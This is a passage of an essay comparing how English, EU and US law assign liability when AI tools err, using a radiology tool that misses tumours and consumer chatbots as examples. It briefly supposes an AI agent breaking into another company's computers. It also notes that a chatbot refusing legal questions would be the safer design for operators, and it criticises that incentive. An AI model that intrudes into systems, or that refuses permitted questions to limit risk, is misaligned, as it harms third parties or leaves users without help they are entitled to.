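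The doctor's inability to check an AI tool's output excuses the doctor, but it also strengthens the patient's case against the developer. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports the taskforce's view that the developer of a tool for reading scans may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely to exist, be hard for radiologists to detect and cause harm.

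The taskforce cites a Canadian case, *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), in which a woman's breast implant ruptured. The manufacturer argued that it had to warn only her surgeon. Canada's Supreme Court accepted that warning the surgeon can be enough, but only if the surgeon then knows nearly as much about the risk as the manufacturer. A developer that has tested its tool on thousands of scans and tells hospitals only that "errors may occur" would not meet that standard.

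The developer still has defences. Mandagere notes that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found that type of failure difficult to predict. The taskforce thinks a developer is more likely to have taken on a duty if it has issued updates to deal with risks. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* points out that this could discourage updates, though the law firm expects developers to worry more that leaving a known fault in place would be careless. That is probably right for a company that sells to hospitals, since hospitals would also stop buying a product with a known fault.

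#### Proving that the fault made a difference

Suppose the developer's published tests show that the tool misses 5 tumours in every 100, but at one hospital it misses 15 because the developer carelessly failed to test it on older X-ray machines. Of those 15 tumours, 5 would have been missed anyway. The chance that the developer's carelessness caused any one patient's missed diagnosis is therefore 10 in 15, or about 67%. That is enough for a civil court, where a claimant has to show that the carelessness more likely than not caused the harm. If the tool instead missed 8 in 100, the chance would be 3 in 8, or about 38%, and all eight patients would lose their claims.

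These figures matter only if there is no better evidence about the individual scan, and testing the software may provide some. The taskforce suggests that experts can rerun a system with different inputs or safeguards. If a corrected version of the tool flags this patient's X-ray, her case is much stronger than it would be on the percentages alone. This test is possible only if someone kept the X-ray and the version of the software that read it. If a developer or hospital should have kept records and did not, a court can judge the patient's evidence generously and the defendant's critically.

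Two exceptions to the ordinary test might also help. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports that the taskforce sees no reason why courts could not apply either to AI. The first applies when several careless parties contribute to the same injury. If poor testing by the developer and poor maintenance by the hospital both made the tool less reliable, the patient might succeed against both without proving that either alone made the difference. The second comes from *Fairchild* (2002), which concerned workers exposed to asbestos by several employers. Scientists could not tell which exposure had caused the cancer, so the House of Lords accepted proof that an employer had materially increased the risk. This exception would let the eight patients prove causation, but judges have been reluctant to extend it to ordinary medical claims.

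The patient must then show that an earlier diagnosis would have helped. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a man's cancer treatment and reduced his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. He lost his claim for the reduced chance because he would probably not have been cured even without the delay. Making the developer pay instead of the hospital would not solve this problem, which cancer patients face whether or not the doctor used AI.

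APIL, which represents lawyers for injured people, feared that courts might hold no one responsible if a system had learned something new after release. The final statement is more reassuring. According to Mandagere, it compares an autonomous system to a child, whose own choices usually do not excuse the adult who carelessly created the danger.

#### Who has a reason to improve the tool?

A hospital that pays damages for an AI tool's errors has a financial reason to reduce those errors, but it cannot rewrite the software. The developer's financial reason to improve the tool depends on how much of the damages it eventually repays. Suppose the errors cost 50 hospitals £10 million a year in total, and the developer could halve that by spending £4 million a year. If the hospitals recover half of what they pay from the developer, the improvement saves the developer only £2.5 million, so it has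 no financial reason to make it. The developer would have to bear more than 80% of the damages before the improvement paid for itself. The hospitals would save the other £2.5 million, but that is only £50,000 each, so none would fund the work alone.

Contracts can correct this. Clyde & Co advise hospitals to insist on an indemnity, a promise by the developer to repay them. An indemnity can also cover errors that were nobody's fault, which a contribution claim cannot. The NHS is large enough to demand one, but a small general practice usually isn't. Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, reports that NHS England has warned practices they "may still be liable" for negligence claims arising from AI transcription tools.

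Making the hospital pay first seems fairer than making the doctor pay, since the hospital chose the tool and decided to stop ordering CT scans for everyone. The patient can also find the hospital more easily than a software company abroad. But this arrangement does not help her if nobody was careless, and it serves future patients poorly if the hospital cannot pass the cost on.

#### Refusing the tool, and building on a general model

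The doctor would have risked liability by refusing to use the tool. According to Mills & Reeve, the taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who does not use a system that is highly effective at finding tumours and available at reasonable cost. A&O Shearman suggest that liability is likely only where the choice of tool could make a major difference to the result. The taskforce also thinks that failing to oversee a system's outputs is likely to be negligent. The doctor may therefore have a duty to use and oversee a tool whose answers she cannot verify. That duty makes sense only if she can oversee the tool's general performance instead of each answer.

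If the hospital's supplier built the tool on another company's general-purpose model, that model's developer will usually not be liable. A&O Shearman call the supplier the "squeezed middle" because hospitals may hold it responsible for errors that it cannot hold the model's developer responsible for. However, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable when a system causes foreseeable kinds of harm by acting autonomously. That description fits a tool that cancels the CT scan itself better than one that only advises a doctor.

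Contributory negligence hardly matters to the patient, who did nothing careless. It could matter to a business that ignored a supplier's instructions or kept using the AI after errors appeared. Mills & Reeve report that people who use AI outside business are less likely to have their damages reduced.

The statement does not bind courts, but judges have followed the taskforce before, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* notes. In December 2019, for example, a High Court judge adopted the taskforce's view that cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin are property.

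### The European Union: the developer pays for defects

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) expressly applies strict product liability to software, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. If our patient were in Germany and the tool were new, she could sue its developer without showing that anyone had tested it badly. If the developer were outside the EU, she could usually sue the importer or the company's representative instead.

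The hospital does not become a manufacturer by using the tool. Similarly, Januschewsky (2026) argues in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT remains liable for her mistakes under the older rules but has not put a product on the market. A hospital could count as a manufacturer if it substantially changes a tool, outside the developer's control, and supplies it to others. The Directive leaves other national claims in place, so the patient can still sue the hospital for negligence or breach of contract.

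Under one provision, somebody else's act or omission does not reduce the developer's liability to the patient, even if it contributed to the harm. If the doctor should have noticed the tumour, the developer of a defective tool still owes the patient full compensation, and can then try to recover part of it from the hospital. A court can reduce the damages only for the injured person's own fault.

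#### A missed tumour is not always a defect

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Nobody can expect a tool to find every tumour. If the developer states that the tool misses 5 in 100 tumours and that is accurate, a court could reasonably decide that the tool is not defective, and the developer would then owe nothing to the patients whose tumours it missed.

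When a product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, courts must take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. This gives claimants an argument when a cancer detection tool misses a tumour. The legislators had things like smoke alarms in mind, and people also use a cancer detection tool to get a warning. But a smoke alarm that misses 5 fires in 100 is a bad one, while a tool with the same miss rate for tumours may be better than any radiologist. Courts will have to decide whether the comparison with radiologists matters.

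The patient has a much easier task with the tool that misses 15 in 100. *Boston Scientific* (2015) concerned pacemakers and implanted defibrillators from batches with an unusually high risk of failure. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a device could be defective because it belonged to such a batch, without proof that the particular device was faulty. That reasoning suits opaque software well, because the error rate across many patients is often all anyone can measure.

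The Directive also makes proof easier. If the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the tool was defective if the developer refuses, if the tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient needs to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The developer can then try to prove the opposite.

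A developer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. That defence would not help with the older X-ray machines, because an ordinary test would have exposed the problem. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland excludes the defence and Germany keeps it. Finland and Sweden propose a lower threshold for the help with complex technology, but a court may need to confirm that the Directive allows this.

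Of these designs, the Directive gives the developer the strongest reason to improve the tool. In the earlier example, a developer that pays all £10 million would gain £1 million by making the improvement. Contract terms that exclude or limit its liability to an injured person have no effect. But a developer that pays only for errors that count as defects also has a reason to publish modest accuracy figures, because these lower what people are entitled to expect of the tool.

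#### Which countries are ready

Member states must apply the Directive from 9 December 2026, and several will be late. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October. In Austria, a consultation on the justice ministry's draft ended on 12 November, but Januschewsky found no government bill had reached parliament by 4 December.

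A patient in a country that misses the deadline generally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company. She has to hope that judges can interpret existing national law in line with it.

The Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A tool that a hospital bought in 2025 therefore stays under the old rules unless a later change is large enough to make it a new product. Those rules left it unclear whether software was a product. Since hospitals keep equipment for years, many patients will not benefit from the Directive for some time.

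Great Britain does not have to follow the Directive, but the Medical Protection Society expects it to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December, because EU product liability law still applies there under the post-Brexit arrangements. A patient in Belfast could then have a claim against a developer that a patient in Manchester would not have. The Society wants the whole United Kingdom to treat AI systems as products subject to strict liability, and argues that this would encourage safer design and make doctors more willing to use AI. The Law Commission planned to consult on reform in the second half of 2026.

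#### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claimants who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, once a claimant had proved that a company broke a duty, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026).

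On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament disagreed about whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Socialists' Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

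Van Sparrentak's comparison is a better argument for the product directive, which already covers software that injures people. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that the directive covers harm to people but not lost money. The withdrawn proposal would have mattered more to people with such financial losses. Kokalari's reply does not help them, because the AI Act regulates companies but does not compensate anyone.

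### American proposals

American patients would mostly rely on state negligence and product liability law. Congress is considering opposing proposals. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous product. Deployers would be liable if they substantially changed a system or dangerously misused it.

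Under the AI LEAD Act, our patient would sue the developer. She could argue that careful testing on older X-ray machines would have led to a safer design, or that the developer should have warned hospitals not to use the tool with those machines. A hospital that had followed the instructions would be in a stronger position than under English law. The developer would have much the same reason to improve the tool as in Europe, although the patient would not get all the help with proof available there. The Act's sponsors wanted AI companies to have the same incentive to make safe products as other manufacturers.

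The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That seems to suit an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers. It might not cover a patient whose X-ray an AI tool describes wrongly, because the doctor decides what to do and the tool has arguably not taken any action against her.

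#### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from civil claims when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses their system to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a description of the model and its design specifications, and give professionals clear documentation of its abilities and known failures. The developer would also have to update this information within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new kind of failure. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing.

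Lummis argued that developers need predictable rules, and that professionals can choose their tools sensibly if they know how the tools work. She denied that the bill gave blanket immunity, and said that licensed professionals should remain ultimately responsible for their advice and decisions. This approach keeps the user-responsibility rule but requires developers to inform users.

In our example, disclosure does not protect the patient. The doctor could learn from the documentation that the tool misses 5 tumours in 100, but not that it had missed this one. The doctor made a reasonable decision and is not liable, and the developer has immunity. If the hospital was also careful, nobody has to compensate the patient.

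Disclosure does help at an earlier stage, because a hospital that reads about poor results on older X-ray machines can buy a different tool or keep ordering CT scans. Rival companies can also use the published failures to win customers, so the developer would still have some reason to improve. But that reason is weak if hospitals have signed long contracts or have no better tool to buy. A developer that discovered its tool was missing 15 in 100 cases could keep its immunity by publishing that figure within 30 days, even if it could have fixed the fault cheaply.

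*Hollis* suggests a better rule. A warning would protect the developer only if it let the professional understand the risk nearly as well as the developer does, and only against claims about risks that the professional could do something about. The developer would remain responsible for errors that nobody can detect from the output.

None of these proposals is law. The AI LEAD and RISE bills will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, and a member would then have to reintroduce them.

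### Treating the company as the practitioner

Utah has tried removing the doctor from the decision. In January 2026, the state and the company Doctronic announced a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions, and the state agreed to waive some of its rules. The system can renew about 190 common medicines, but not controlled drugs such as strong painkillers. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the system can then issue later ones on its own. It passes uncertain cases to a doctor.

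Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance for the system, much as a doctor would. This arrangement avoids the main unfairness of the user-responsibility rule, because no doctor signs a decision that she cannot check. It also uses human review to gather evidence about the system before reducing that review. However, reviewing 250 cases can miss a rare error. If the system makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 renewals, there is a 78% chance that none will occur in the first 250.

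Suppose a company ran our patient's X-ray service in the same way. She could sue the company and argue that its reading fell below the standard of a competent radiologist, without having to explain what went wrong inside the software. But no radiologist could have seen the tumour, so she would lose under that standard. She would need a court to compare the system with other good systems, or to ask whether a competent radiologist would have ordered the CT scan. The second argument is strong because her doctor used to do that.

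An insurer pays only when the company is liable, so insurance does not settle who is liable. It does give the insurer a financial reason to study the company's errors and raise the premium if they are frequent. Renewing a prescription that a doctor has already judged suitable is also much safer than looking for cancer, so success in Utah would be weak evidence that a state should allow the same for X-rays.

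The table shows how the patient would fare under each design, assuming that her doctor acted reasonably.

| | Who pays her | What she has to prove, besides the harm | Who has a reason to improve the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| English law | The hospital or the developer | Carelessness by one of them | The hospital, and the developer if it has to repay |
| EU Directive | The developer | A defect, with some help from the court | The developer |
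| AI LEAD Act | The developer | Defective design, poor warnings or an unreasonably dangerous product | The developer |
| RISE Act | Nobody, if the hospital was careful | Recklessness or worse by the developer | The developer, if disclosed errors cost it sales |
| Utah's model | The company that runs the system, or its insurer | Care below the professional standard | The company and its insurer |

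### When the user is a member of the public

If the same patient shows her X-ray to a chatbot at home, is reassured and never sees a doctor, there is no hospital to sue, and under English law the claim depends on who supplied the chatbot. A&O Shearman report the taskforce's view that a chatbot's developer is unlikely to count as making a statement to its users. A business that presents a chatbot as speaking on its behalf probably does count as making one. A private clinic could therefore be liable for its own chatbot's reassurance, while the developer of a general chatbot might not be. Clear labels and disclaimers would make the clinic's liability less likely.

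The EU Directive might not cover her either. In 2021, the Court of Justice decided a case against the Austrian newspaper publisher Krone, whose health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the error was in the advice and not in the paper it was printed on. The new Directive also excludes information as such, but it includes software. A chatbot is software that produces information, so courts will have to decide whether a dangerous answer is a defect in the product or just bad advice. The stronger argument is that it is a defect if the system regularly produces such answers, because the developer built the system and can correct it.

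California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, directly regulates companion chatbots, which give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. It excludes bots that companies use only for customer service. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referring users at risk to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must tell users they know to be children to take a break and remind them that the chatbot is not human. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

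A person injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This suits dangers that users cannot be expected to notice, such as a missing referral when they are in crisis. A family would still have to link the violation to the injury, but proving that the operator broke a specific duty is simpler than proving that the whole design was careless. The law does not require medical or legal advice to be accurate, so it would not help the patient or the tenant with an eviction notice.

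New York's Senate Bill 7263 would help both of them. It would make a chatbot's operator liable if the chatbot gives a substantive response that would amount to the unlicensed practice of medicine, law or certain other professions if a person gave it. The operator could not avoid liability merely by telling users that they were talking to a machine. Users could sue for their actual losses, and for legal costs if the violation was wilful. Companies that only license their technology to the operator would be exempt. A Senate committee approved the bill early in 2026, but it will lapse at the end of the year unless New York enacts it.

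Under this bill, the tenant would have to show that the chatbot gave her legal advice on her own situation, rather than general information about eviction, and that the advice cost her money. She would not have to prove that the company was careless or overcome the argument that she should have checked the advice. People who help tenants without being lawyers already find it hard to tell legal advice from general information, and a chatbot can go from one to the other in a single sentence by applying a rule to the dates she typed in.

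The bill's main weakness is that it prohibits correct advice as well as wrong advice. A company could reduce its risk by making the chatbot more accurate, but refusing the question would be safer. A narrower rule could allow personal advice and make the operator liable when it fails to take reasonable care over accuracy, even if it gave a general disclaimer. The tenant would then have more to prove, but she could still ask the chatbot what deadline she has for replying to her landlord.
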